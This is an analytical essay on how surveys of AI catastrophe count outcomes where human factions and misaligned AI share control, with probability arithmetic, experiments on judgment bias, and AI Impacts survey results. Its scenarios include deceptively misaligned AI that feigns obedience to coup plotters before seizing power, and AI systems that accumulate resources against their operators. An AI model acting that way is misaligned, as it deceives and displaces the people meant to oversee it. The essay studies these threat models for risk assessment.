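# How surveys of AI catastrophe count outcomes that mix human and AI control

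## What a mixed outcome is and how it can be counted twice or not at all

Surveys of AI catastrophe ask people to estimate the probability that AI will do grave and lasting harm to humanity. The respondents are mostly AI researchers, experienced forecasters and specialists in AI risk. No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can calculate the probability from past cases, and the answers are judgments. They are still useful for weighing one danger against another.

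A survey may split AI catastrophe into separate questions, with one about AI systems that escape human control and take power for themselves and another about people who use AI to make themselves dictators. Some futures fit both descriptions. A respondent may include the probability of such a future in both answers or in neither, and adding the answers then gives a total that is too high or too low.

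### Two takeovers and the ground between them

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers or operators did not intend. In a *misaligned AI takeover*, AI systems gain lasting control over the world against the wishes of the people who built or deployed them. The philosopher Adam Bales summarizes the usual case for concern in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. Some future systems will probably act in pursuit of goals. Money, technology and influence help with almost any goal, so a wide range of systems would have reason to acquire them, and systems that outnumber and outperform people might succeed. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, but he thinks the possibility is worth studying.

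In an *AI-enabled human takeover*, a person or small group uses AI to gain lasting, unaccountable power over everyone else. Even a dictator today depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) how that dependence could end. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal to them alone, or build in loyalties that nobody else can detect. A few people could also keep exclusive access to systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, hacking and strategy. Forethought deals mainly with coups inside one country, but argues that a coup in the country leading AI development could lead to control over the rest of the world, and that the coup's leaders might use AI to keep power indefinitely.

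A *mixed outcome* is a lasting bad future in which a small human group and misaligned AI systems both hold control, at the same time or one after the other.

Human and machine responsibility can be hard to separate even when nobody tries to seize power. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Katja Grace (2020) discussed a common way of sorting AI disasters by who wanted them. In misuse, the people involved wanted the bad outcome. In misalignment, the AI wanted it and its human creators did not. In an accident, the people in power did not want it, and it happened through error. She then described a case that is very hard to sort this way.

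Bob is thinking of buying an AI system to plan his business's strategy. The firm will thrive with it and struggle without it. Many other companies are buying such systems, and Bob suspects that if this continues, the systems will control everything within several hundred years. He buys one anyway, just as firms run petrol vehicles whatever their owners believe about the climate. Over time the systems accumulate resources and influence, and their goal turns out to be only that certain businesses nominally succeed. They eventually put all the resources in the universe into many thriving twenty-first-century companies, and the future is worthless.

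The outcome in this story looks like misalignment because the values that win out belong to the AI systems. It also looks like misuse, because people like Bob knowingly chose it over a long and glorious human future in which their own firms did less well. It may also have been an accident by the developers or legislators who let the decision fall to Bob. Grace thought that Bob and the AI chose the outcome together, and that it "needed both Bob to be a misuser and the AI to be misaligned". She considered this a natural way for an economy to destroy the future, not a weird corner case.

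If Bob refused to buy, the systems would presumably still spread through other firms, so the charge of misuse fits the buyers as a group better than it fits him. Bob also ends up with a good business but no power over anyone. People and AI jointly cause the disaster in his story but don't share control, so it is not a mixed outcome as defined above. It still shows that "the AI did it" and "people did it" can both be true of one disaster, which is enough to create the counting problem.

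### The figurehead, the succession and the partnership

Three invented futures make the difficulty concrete.

In the *figurehead* case, a president uses AI systems to defeat his opponents and then puts those systems in charge of the army, the police and the economy. He still signs decrees, but the systems do not share his aims, and he can no longer overrule them or switch them off.

In the *succession*, a junta seizes power with AI systems that obey it and rules for some years. It then brings in newer, more capable systems, which turn out to be misaligned and permanently take control from the junta.

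In the *partnership*, a political faction and a misaligned AI system each see that they cannot take power alone. They make a deal, each knowing what the other is, and then rule jointly over everyone else.

All three cases have some basis beyond imagination, but some are better supported than others. The figurehead has a historical parallel in kings, who, as the computer scientist David Duvenaud has pointed out, began with absolute power and ended up with very little freedom to act. Forethought's report describes something close to the succession. People might stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to be obedient, and the coup might work for a while, "until the deceptively misaligned AI systems seize power themselves". There the same systems help the plotters and then replace them, whereas in the succession a later generation replaces them. Forethought also considers it less likely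 that anyone would attempt a coup with AI that is obviously misaligned, which counts against the partnership, where the faction knows that its AI is misaligned.

A world with a human figurehead could count as an AI takeover, a human takeover, or both. Lukas Finnveden, one of the report's co-authors, had argued in an online discussion that once somebody has carried out an AI-enabled coup, the remaining risk of AI takeover is much lower, partly because systems that win power and hand it back to the person who asked for it appear to be well aligned. Another participant objected that misaligned systems might simply find humans useful for a time. Finnveden conceded that the answer depended on definitions. He asked whether it would be a human or an AI takeover if the AIs were all but certain to win in the end, but for now kept a leader who thought he was in charge because he was useful to them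 in dealings with other countries. If that is an AI takeover, his original claim can stand, but if it is a human takeover, AI takeover remains quite likely after a human one. The events are the same under either label, and, as he remarked, so are the practical stakes.

Careful definitions do not settle the matter either, because they draw the line in different places. Surveys use *disempowerment* for humanity's permanent loss of control over its future, but they usually leave open who must lose control. Bales splits the idea into three. Under "domination", AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Under "incapacitation", people lose the capacity to build decent lives. Under "disenfranchisement", humans lose their influence over the shape of civilisation, which Bales defines so strictly that humanity is not disenfranchised if a single human dictator still steers events by whim. The partnership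 therefore involves domination by AI but at most partial disenfranchisement, because the faction keeps a say. The figurehead case comes much closer to full disenfranchisement. But if the systems let the president have his way and shape what he wants, Bales says this is not disenfranchisement, although it raises similar issues.

Samuel Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* covers catastrophes caused mainly by human decisions, including stable totalitarianism, and excludes those in which AI works clearly and directly against its operators' decisions. This rule excludes the succession, which ends in a revolt against the operators, and probably includes the partnership. Whether it includes the figurehead depends on whether systems that have drifted out of a president's control are "clearly and directly" defying him.

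Most of these differences are between inclusive and exclusive readings of the terms. On an *inclusive reading*, "AI takeover" covers every case in which AI gains control, whether or not a human group shares it. On an *exclusive reading*, it covers only cases in which AI gains control and no human group shares it. "Human takeover" can be read in the same two ways, and Martin's rule is closer to the exclusive reading. Respondents will also differ over how long power must last. A human takeover means lasting power, and some respondents will feel that a junta that falls after ten years never had it, while others will count the junta because it took over the world and lost it only to its own machines. Both views are reasonable. Unless a survey asks respondents which reading they used, readers can't tell from the published percentages.

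### Adding the answers

Let A stand for AI takeover and H for human takeover, both on the inclusive reading. The probability that at least one of them happens is

P(A or H) = P(A) + P(H) − P(A and H)

We subtract the last term because the first two both include the overlap. If 19 of 100 hospital patients have heart disease, 13 have diabetes and 7 have both, then 19 + 13 − 7, or 25, have at least one of the two illnesses. Adding 19 and 13 without subtracting 7 would give 32, which counts seven people twice.

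The same numbers, which are invented for illustration, also work for takeovers. Suppose a respondent assigns a probability of 12% to AI takeover with no human group in control, 6% to human takeover with no misaligned AI in control, 7% to a mixed outcome, and 75% to none of these. The four outcomes form a *partition*, meaning that exactly one of them must happen, so their probabilities add to 100%. The correct total for takeovers of any kind is 12 + 6 + 7, again 25%.

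Now a survey asks this respondent two separate questions, one about AI takeover and one about human takeover. The answers depend on the readings.

| Reading of "AI takeover" | Reading of "human takeover" | AI answer | Human answer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | Inclusive | 19% | 13% | 32% |
| Exclusive | Exclusive | 12% | 6% | 18% |
| Inclusive | Exclusive | 19% | 6% | 25% |
| Exclusive | Inclusive | 12% | 13% | 25% |

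If the respondent reads both questions inclusively, the sum is 7 points too high because both answers include the mixed outcome. This is *double counting*. If the respondent reads both exclusively, neither answer includes it and the sum is 7 points too low, which is *omission*. Subtracting the exclusive sum from 100% to find the chance of avoiding takeover then gives 82%, although the respondent believes it is 75%.

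The total is right only in the two remaining combinations, where the respondent reads the questions inconsistently and so counts the mixed outcome in just one answer. AI takeover accounts for 76% of that total in one combination and 48% in the other, depending on which answer includes the mixed outcome.

A sample's average answers can also add to the right total by luck. Suppose that every respondent holds the beliefs above, and that half read both questions inclusively and half read both exclusively. The average answers are 15.5% and 9.5%, which add to 25%, although no single respondent's answers do. More generally, if a fraction *p* of the sample reads the AI question inclusively and a fraction *q* reads the human question inclusively, the averages add to 18 + 7(*p* + *q*) percentage points. That equals 25 only when *p* and *q* sum to 1. If three quarters of the sample read both questions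 inclusively, the averages add to 28.5%.

The problem is worse with medians. In that last sample the median answers are 19% and 13%, which add to 32%, just as if everyone had read the questions inclusively. This happens even if only a bare majority read them that way. Real samples are messier, because respondents disagree about the future as well as about what the words mean, and because their beliefs may change when the categories do, as experiments on lists of causes have found.

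### What 19% and 13% can tell a reader

Readers usually have only the published answers. If these are 19% for AI takeover and 13% for human takeover, and a reader knows that both are inclusive, what can the reader conclude about the total?

If the respondent thinks the two takeovers never happen together, the overlap is zero and the total is 32%. If every human takeover would also involve misaligned AI in control, the overlap is 13%, the smaller of the two figures, and the total is 19%. The total could therefore be anywhere from 19% to 32%, and asking more people the same two questions would not narrow that range.

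Estimating the overlap requires an assumption about how the two events are related. If they are independent, the overlap is about 2.5% (19% times 13%) and the total is about 29.5%. But independence is a strong assumption, and the arguments Finnveden made in the same discussion show why. A coup leader has to trust AI systems to seize power for him, and he cannot easily have people check those systems, because most people oppose what he is doing. That gives misaligned systems an opening, which would make the overlap larger than independence implies. But a leader who ends up in control has some evidence that his systems were aligned, which would make the overlap smaller. The two percentages are not enough to determine which effect is stronger.

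The range from 19% to 32% also assumes that both answers are inclusive. If both are exclusive, the total is 32% plus the probability of mixed outcomes, which neither answer counts. If one is inclusive and the other exclusive, the total is exactly 32%. Without knowing how respondents read the questions, a reader can therefore conclude only that the total is at least 19%.

### Where the error enters

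Survey questions can legitimately overlap. A hospital can publish one figure for heart disease and another for diabetes, even though some patients have both. Likewise, if the aim is to learn how likely AI systems are to end up in control, with or without human partners, the inclusive 19% is the correct answer. Errors arise when someone adds or subtracts the answers, or compares them as if they were competing outcomes. If the answers are meant to be used in these ways, the survey has to specify where mixed outcomes belong.

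Subtraction can mislead even when the total is right. Suppose a reader gets the true total of 25% from another question and subtracts the 19% for AI takeover to find the probability of human takeover. The remaining 6% covers only human takeover without misaligned AI in control, while the respondent assigns 13% to human takeover in all its forms.

Comparing the two answers is safer in one respect. If a respondent reads both questions the same way, the gap stays at 6 points (19 minus 13, or 12 minus 6), because the mixed outcome is counted in both answers or in neither. The ratio does change, from about one and a half to two. If the respondent reads the questions differently, even the order can change. A respondent who answers 12% for AI takeover and 13% for human takeover seems to think human takeover is slightly more likely, and one who answers 19% and 6% seems to think AI takeover is about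 three times as likely, but both may have the same beliefs about the future. People also compare the two as alternatives outside surveys. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson (2025) asks which would be worse in expectation, and a mixed outcome doesn't clearly belong on either side.

People want to know the total probability of existential catastrophe, and each danger's share of it, mainly to set priorities. EA Forum's *Total existential risk*, an entry in an online reference work on effective altruism, explains that the total lets people compare particular risks by how much each contributes to it. The entry states one assumption behind this comparison, that the catastrophes differ in probability but hardly at all in severity. Davidson's argument, if it is right, casts doubt on that assumption, and anyone who weights the two takeovers differently will need to know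 how much of the probability belongs to mixed outcomes. Comparing risks this way also requires the contributions to add up to the total, and they do not when answers overlap.

A funder might follow a crude but easy rule and divide $100 million between the two dangers in proportion to their probabilities. The funder would spend about $41 million on work against human takeover using the inclusive answers and about $33 million using the exclusive ones, even though the respondent's beliefs are the same in both cases. Mixed outcomes make up 28% of the risk and belong to neither heading alone.

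A better-informed funder would ask what each kind of work could prevent. The answer depends on what the mixed outcomes are like as well as how likely they are. If they all resemble the partnership, in which each side needs the other, then stopping either side prevents the outcome. Ending the threat of misaligned AI would lower the total risk from 25% to 6%, a reduction of 19 points, and ending the threat of human takeover would lower it to 12%, a reduction of 13. Each figure is correct on its own, but they add up to 32 points, more than the total risk, because both include the 7% of mixed outcomes. If the mixed outcomes all resemble the succession, the junta would still be in power if the newer systems had been obedient. Ending misalignment would then turn the 7% into plain human takeovers and lower the total by 12 points instead of 19.

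## Experiments on how a list of causes changes probability judgments

The calculations so far assume that respondents have settled beliefs about the future and report them exactly, so errors can come only from how they read the question. Real respondents seldom have a probability of an AI takeover already in mind. They form one when they read the question, and what the question mentions affects the number they give. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s by asking people about cars that won't start, the weather, share prices and job applications. None of these experiments concerns AI takeover, so any lessons for surveys of AI catastrophe have to be inferred from other topics.

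### Causes that drop off the list

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a system's failure and branches into possible causes. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) drew trees for a car that will not start and varied how much of the tree people saw.

Some of the groups were experienced mechanics. The full tree had seven main branches: the battery charge, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". The last is a *catch-all*, the category that makes a list exhaustive. One group of mechanics saw the full tree, imagined 100 cases in which a car fails to start, and estimated how many belonged to each branch. A second group saw a tree without three of the main branches.

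If the second group noticed the omissions, they should have assigned more failures to the catch-all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mechanics who see the full tree attribute 30 of the 100 failures to the three branches missing from the shorter tree, and 10 to all other problems. Mechanics who see the shorter tree should then attribute 40 to all other problems, because shortening the diagram doesn't change why cars fail. But people were "quite insensitive to what had been left out", according to the summary of *Fault Trees*. They did not assign all the missing failures to the catch-all, and since the cases still had to add up to 100, they assigned the rest to the remaining branches. People also judged a branch more important when they saw it split into two separate branches.

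Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations of the shortfall. People may not think of causes missing from the tree (availability). They may think of these causes but assign them to one of the remaining branches, whose label is vague enough to fit (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the tree and assume that it includes everything important (credibility).

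For mixed outcomes, it matters a lot which explanation applies. A respondent who never thinks of the partnership leaves it out of every answer, which lowers the total. The total is unaffected if the respondent thinks of it and counts it under "AI takeover".

A survey can therefore offer a catch-all option and still undercount mixed outcomes. The respondent from the previous section puts 12% on AI takeover alone, 6% on human takeover alone, 7% on a mixed outcome and 75% on none of these. If a survey lists the two unmixed takeovers, "no takeover" and "something else", this respondent should put 7% on "something else". If they put only 3% there and spread the other 4 points over the other three options in proportion to their size, "no takeover" rises to about 78% and the total risk of takeover falls from 25% to about 22%. "No takeover" gains most of those 4 points because it was already the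 largest option.

### Parts that seem likelier than the whole

In probability theory a probability belongs to an event, whatever anyone calls it. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge descriptions of events instead, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some amount of *support*, which is roughly the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. If A and B are the two possibilities under consideration, the judged probability of A rather than B is

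P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) is the support for A. If a takeover of some kind has 25 units of support and no takeover has 75, the judged probability of a takeover is 25%.

Describing a possibility in more detail, which Tversky and Koehler call *unpacking*, brings more evidence to mind and so adds support for it. People therefore judge a possibility more probable when it is unpacked and less probable when the alternative is unpacked.

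The theory also predicts that with only two possibilities, people's judgments will sum to 100%. When people judge three or more possibilities one at a time, each against everything else, it predicts that their answers will tend to sum to more than 100%. Tversky and Koehler call such judgments *subadditive*, meaning that the whole receives a lower probability than the sum of its parts, and report that experiments confirmed both predictions.

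*Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) reports answers from 603 Americans that illustrate the pattern, though the study's main purpose was different. Ding and Feldman asked half the sample how likely it was that the hottest day of the coming week at Chicago's O'Hare airport would be Sunday, and how likely it was not to be Sunday. The average answers were 26.7% and 71.0%, which add up to almost 98%. Of five such pairs of questions, each asked in two wordings, only one had a total that differed from 100% by more than chance could easily explain.

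But only one day of the week can be the hottest, if we ignore ties. Ding and Feldman asked only about Sunday, which their respondents had no obvious reason to prefer. If each of the other days had also received 26.7%, the total would have been 187%. The median answer was 15%, which would give a total of only 105%, so much of the excess comes from people who gave very high answers. They also asked how likely IBM's share price was to rise more than that of any other company in the Dow Jones index, which has 30 companies. The median was 5%, which would give 150% if people answered the same way about every company. These totals are extrapolations, and a famous company may attract higher answers than an obscure one. Still, overlap cannot explain the excess, because two days cannot both be the hottest.

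Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky refined the theory in 1997 by separating two steps at which a probability can grow. Suppose that event A is the same as "B or C". Naming B and C inside a single question can add support, and asking about them in separate questions can add more:

s(A) ≤ s(B or C) ≤ s(B) + s(C)

People may therefore give a higher probability for "a takeover by AI systems, by people or by both together" than for "a takeover", and if they are asked about each of these causes separately, their answers may add up to an even higher total.

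*Support Theory* also reports that subadditivity is weaker when people estimate frequencies, as the mechanics did with their 100 cars, than when they estimate probabilities. It is stronger when the evidence is compatible with several possibilities at once, as evidence about AI takeover often is. For example, news that AI systems have become better at hacking makes it easier to imagine both the systems seizing power and a general using them to seize it. A respondent can count the same news in full towards each possibility.

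### The pull towards equal shares

Someone who knows nothing about ten candidates for a prize might reasonably give each a 10% chance. Psychologists call this equal share an *ignorance prior*. It is 1/K for K possibilities, so it depends on how a person divides them up. *Partition dependence* is the finding that people's judgments shift with that division even when they know something about the subject.

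Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, produced the effect by changing a few words. They asked some university students how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week. This wording suggests two possibilities, that Sunday is hotter or that it is not, and an equal share of 1/2 for each. They asked other students how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities and an equal share of 1/7 for each. In the 94-person experiment that included this question, 49% of answers to the second kind of wording matched the smaller equal share, compared with 19% of answers to the first.

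Another of their experiments gave people evidence to base their estimates on. Participants learned that a company would hire 10 of 100 applicants and that a recommendation letter described one of them, K.T., as cheerful, bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways. Among 73 participants, the median estimate of her chance of a job offer was 40% with the yes-or-no wording and 23% with the wording that compared her with the other applicants.

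Ding and Feldman repeated four of these experiments on their much larger sample, with updated details. Half the participants saw every question in the yes-or-no wording, where the equal share is always 50%.

| Event | Equal share in the comparison wording | Average answer, yes-or-no wording | Average answer, comparison wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 14% | 31.9% | 26.7% |
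| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse scoring title | 14% | 27.7% | 25.1% |
| IBM's share price rises most of 30 | 3% | 19.8% | 18.0% |
| The warmest day falls on a weekday | 71% | 56.8% | 66.9% |
| K.T. receives a job offer | 10% | 59.9% | 47.5% |

The comparison wording raised answers to the weekday question, where the equal share is five sevenths. If the wording had simply made people more cautious, it would have lowered every answer. The difference between wordings was clear for the weather and job questions, but it was statistically significant on only one of two tests for lacrosse and on neither for IBM. Most of the effects were smaller than in 2003.

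Another experiment let participants choose between a certain $10 and a bet that paid $50 if one company's share price rose more than any other in the Dow Jones index that day. In 2003, Fox and Rottenstreich used General Motors as the company, and 23% of participants took the bet with the yes-or-no wording, compared with 11% with the other wording. Ding and Feldman used IBM, because General Motors had left the index, and found 21% and 24%. Their result makes it doubtful that the wording changes what people would bet on their beliefs. However, their participants chose between imaginary sums, while Fox and Rottenstreich paid out on some of the choices.

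These experiments varied the wording of a question and left people to divide the possibilities themselves. The effect may well be stronger when a survey gives people a list of categories, but that is an inference, because these experiments did not test such lists.

### Two, three and four categories

A simple formula shows what the pull could do to a survey about takeovers. Robert Clemen and Canan Ulu, in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model a judgment as a weighted combination of the support for an event and a prior belief in equal shares. In simplified form,

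answer = (1 − w) × belief + w / K

where K is the number of categories and w is the weight on equal shares. The table below applies this to the same respondent as before, whose true total for takeovers is 25%. A weight of 10% is an assumption, not a measurement. The column for complete ignorance shows a respondent with no beliefs at all, for whom w is 100%.

| Categories offered | Takeover total under complete ignorance | Takeover total with a 10% weight |
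|---|---|---|
| Two: takeover; no takeover | 50% | 27.5% |
| Three: AI takeover, with or without a human group in control; human takeover without misaligned AI in control; no takeover | 67% | 29.2% |
| Four: AI takeover without a human group; human takeover without misaligned AI; mixed outcome; no takeover | 75% | 30.0% |

Each list covers every outcome without overlap, but the total rises because takeovers make up a larger share of the categories in each successive list. Splitting "no takeover" into two kinds of good future would bring the four-category total back down to 28.5%.

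The relative distortion is largest for small probabilities. A respondent who believes mixed outcomes have a 1% probability would report 3.4% in the four-category version, more than three times as much. Adding a category for mixed outcomes prevents respondents from forgetting them, but it may also inflate their reported probability, and readers cannot separate the two effects from the published figure alone.

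### Experts and attempted remedies

Knowledge should weaken the pull, since people with firm beliefs have less need of a default. Ding and Feldman's review of earlier work notes that Fox and Clemen (2005) and Kelly See and colleagues explored how expertise and confidence influence it. The review also describes a study of choices rather than probabilities, in which experienced human resources professionals chose candidates from lists grouped by gender, nationality or university. Like other people, they picked candidates who varied more on whichever characteristic defined the groups.

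Together with the result for mechanics, this suggests that professional experience does not make people immune to the effect. AI researchers may be even less able than mechanics to judge the probabilities, because they have no past AI takeovers to learn from, whereas mechanics have seen many cars that would not start. Researchers' expertise covers the systems involved but not how often they end in catastrophe.

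One possible remedy is to ask for a range of probabilities. A person who knows nothing can answer "between 0% and 100%", which does not depend on the number of categories. Participants in the two studies of *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* gave lower and upper probabilities, but these still depended on how the outcomes were divided into categories.

Clemen and Ulu tried to remove this bias by subtracting one answer from another. In the simplified formula above, equal shares add the same amount to every yes-or-no answer (5 points at a 10% weight), so the subtraction cancels it. Our respondent would report 27.5% for takeovers of any kind and 22.1% for AI takeover on the inclusive reading. The difference of 5.4% is close to the true 6% for human takeover without misaligned AI in control, while a direct yes-or-no question about that outcome would produce 10.4%. The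 method depends on the formula being right and on respondents giving equal shares the same weight in both answers.

### Percentages and odds

The format of the answer can matter far more than the categories. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of forecasting, ran a tournament on existential risk from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together experts on such risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, as the institute explained in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The institute also put some of the questions to members of the public. These were college graduates, largely from the United Kingdom and the United States, according to an account Bridget Williams wrote with the institute.

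In the public survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when answers were given as a percentage, but 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower, when they were given as 1 in X. The second version also included examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, so the format may not explain the whole difference. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect thousands of times smaller would be very large.

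This helps in judging how large an error double counting could cause, though it is not evidence of overlap, because both versions asked about one event. Adding two answers can at most double the correct total, since the chance that at least one of two events happens cannot be smaller than the chance of the likelier one. The error from omitting mixed outcomes has no such limit, because a respondent who expects every takeover to be mixed, and who reads each question as excluding mixed outcomes, will answer 0% to both.

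### Overlap in meaning and inflation by unpacking

Suppose a respondent gives 25% for takeovers of any kind, but their answers to narrower questions add up to 32%. Overlap could explain the difference if two of the narrower answers include the same mixed outcomes, which have a probability of 7%. This would be double counting in the strict sense, and subtracting the 7% would correct it.

Unpacking could produce the same total. In answer to three separate questions, a respondent might give 15% to AI takeover with no human group in control, 9% to human takeover with no misaligned AI in control, and 8% to mixed outcomes. These categories don't overlap. The answers add to 32% because the respondent judged each possibility more likely when considering it separately. Sharper definitions would remove overlap but not the effect of unpacking, and they might increase that effect if they describe more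 ways for a takeover to happen.

A survey could try to distinguish overlap from unpacking by asking the same people for the probabilities of AI takeover, human takeover, both together, and at least one of the two. If overlap is the only problem, the sum of the first two answers minus the third will equal the fourth. If the result is higher than the fourth, unpacking is a likely cause. However, "both together" is a detailed description, so people may overestimate its probability, which would hide some of the inflation. The test also cannot detect a pull towards 50% that adds the same amount to all four answers, because the additions cancel.

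Most surveys include only the first two questions, for which the experiments predict errors in different directions. The fault-tree results suggest that respondents will give little thought to mixed outcomes if no question mentions them. This could happen even when the survey's definition of AI takeover includes such outcomes, since a respondent may accept that the figurehead case counts but not think of it when answering. The answer would then be closer to 12% than to 19%.

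Support theory predicts that the two answers will add up to more than the answer to one question about takeovers in general. If only one of the two questions includes a vivid account of how power might change hands, its answer will also be too high relative to the other.

Partition dependence also raises both answers if respondents think each event is less likely than not, because each question has two options, yes and no, so an equal share is 50%. With a 10% weight on equal shares, a respondent who reads both questions exclusively would report 15.8% instead of 12% for AI takeover, and 10.4% instead of 6% for human takeover. These add to 26.2%, close to the true total of 25%, even though neither answer includes any mixed outcomes.

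## The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts is a research project led by Katja Grace, who wrote the story of Bob and his AI strategist. Since 2016 it has asked AI researchers how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines about its 2023 survey reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The questions behind that figure cover more than extinction, and their wording doesn't make clear whether a future ruled by a dictator and his AI systems counts toward the 5%.

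### Four waves

The first wave, in 2016, had 352 respondents, and the second, in 2022, had 738. Both surveys went to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 AI Impacts added four publication venues and received 2,778 responses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2025 journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 waves together.

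In 2023 the team looked for the email addresses of everyone who had published at the six venues in the previous year and found about 20,000. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered $50 for taking part. About 15% of those contacted answered at least one question. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts put most questions to a random subset of respondents, so a question can have only a few hundred answers even though thousands of people took the survey.

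AI Impacts carried out the fourth wave in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses (10%), and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues.

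### A part that scored higher than the whole

In 2022 AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely "future AI advances" were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It asked others how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause the same outcome. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause that outcome. But the median answer was 5% among the 149 people asked the first question and 10% among the 162 asked the second.

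Each respondent saw only one version, chosen at random, so this does not show that any individual was incoherent. Two random groups of about 150 people will also differ somewhat by chance, and a median can turn a small difference into a large one because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. The median is 10% if slightly more than half of a group answers 10% or more, but it drops to the next common answer, often 5%, if slightly fewer than half do.

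This happened in the 2023 wave. It repeated both questions and added a third, which limited the broad question to the next 100 years. The medians and means come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and the other figures come from Grace and colleagues' article.

| Version of the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
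| Narrow: inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Broad, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The median answer to the narrow question is twice the median for the broad one, but the shares of respondents who answered 10% or more differ by only 4 percentage points. If both groups held the same views, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

Chance is still not a very satisfying explanation, because the same reversal appeared in two waves, and in 2023 it also appeared in the mean, which does not jump between round numbers. But the version with a 100-year limit had a lower mean than the broad question, as it should.

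The wording may have contributed, since naming a cause can make an outcome seem more likely, as the experiments on unpacking found. Some respondents may also have misread the narrow question, which asked for the probability of "human inability to control" AI causing extinction. They may have assumed that control was already lost and estimated how likely extinction would be after that. That probability can easily be higher than the probability of both losing control and going extinct as a result. The published percentages do not show how many people, if any, read the question this way.

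In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, her reply to common criticisms of the surveys, Grace argues that if some people put at least 5% on a catastrophe at any time, others at least 5% on one within a century, and others at least 5% on "a more specific version of the problem", then the group as a whole puts at least 5% on catastrophe from all causes. The logic is sound, but it also supports a higher figure. The median for the more specific version was 10%, so the group should put at least 10% on the broad question, yet the people asked that question directly had a median of 5%. Grace's 5% is the more cautious figure to quote, and it holds whichever group is closer to the truth.

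The reversal also means that subtracting the narrow answer from the broad one does not give the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI advances but not by losing control of AI. Such catastrophes would include a takeover by a dictator whose AI systems obey him perfectly. With the 2023 means, the subtraction is 16.2% − 19.4%, or −3.2 percentage points. A probability cannot be negative, so the difference must reflect something other than human takeover, and there is no way to tell from it how large the real probability is.

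### What changed in the 2024 wave

The median answer to the broad question rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the 2024 wave, and the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%, according to Portfolio. The mean of the 1,489 answers to all three versions was 18.2%. Of these respondents, 51% answered 10% or more, and 26% answered 25% or more.

Opinion changed less than the doubling of the median suggests. Combining the three versions in the same way for 2023 shows that about 47% of respondents gave an answer of 10% or more. An increase of roughly 4 points was enough to raise that share above one half. The sample and response rate also changed, so some of the increase may come from who replied.

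Portfolio does not report a separate result for the narrow question, so it is unclear whether the reversal persisted, but the pooled mean gives a hint. If AI Impacts divided the versions as it had in 2023, with about half the answers going to the broad question and a quarter to each of the others, then the narrow and 100-year questions averaged about 18.1% between them. In 2023 the 100-year question came out 1.8 points below the broad one. If it was again at least a point lower, the narrow question averaged more than 18.3%, and the reversal persisted in the means. If the 100-year question averaged about the same as the broad one, so did the narrow one, and the reversal had mostly disappeared.

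The medians may not have followed the same pattern as the means. The broad question's median is now 10%, so the reversal seen in the earlier waves would recur only if the narrow question's median were above 10%. A tie would not be surprising.

### Who is "the human species"?

Grace explains in the AI Impacts FAQ that the questions mention disempowerment because the team was interested in futures that are effectively the end of humanity, including those in which some people are still alive. But "disempowerment of the human species" can be read strictly, to mean that no human has real control over the future, or widely, to include futures in which nearly everyone has lost control but a few people still have it.

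The succession fits under either reading, because no human is in charge at the end. It also fits the narrow question, because the junta could not control its AI, although a respondent who attributes the outcome more to the coup than to the AI might hesitate to count it. The 100-year version is harder to apply if the junta takes power in 90 years and loses it 20 years later, because most people would become powerless before the deadline but the species as a whole only after it.

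In the figurehead case, the answer depends on how much weight a respondent gives to the president remaining in office. A respondent who looks at who actually has control will count this future in both questions. Another, seeing a living president who signs decrees and gives speeches, will conclude that the country has a dictator but the human species still has some power. The word "severe" adds to the doubt, because the president and his subjects may be comfortable.

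In the partnership, the faction has real power. On the strict reading, neither question covers this outcome, because some humans still rule and so the species has not been disempowered. On the wide reading, the broad question covers it. Whether the narrow question does is less clear, because the faction never had control of the AI system. It made a deal with a system it could not control, which may or may not count as a catastrophe caused by "inability to control".

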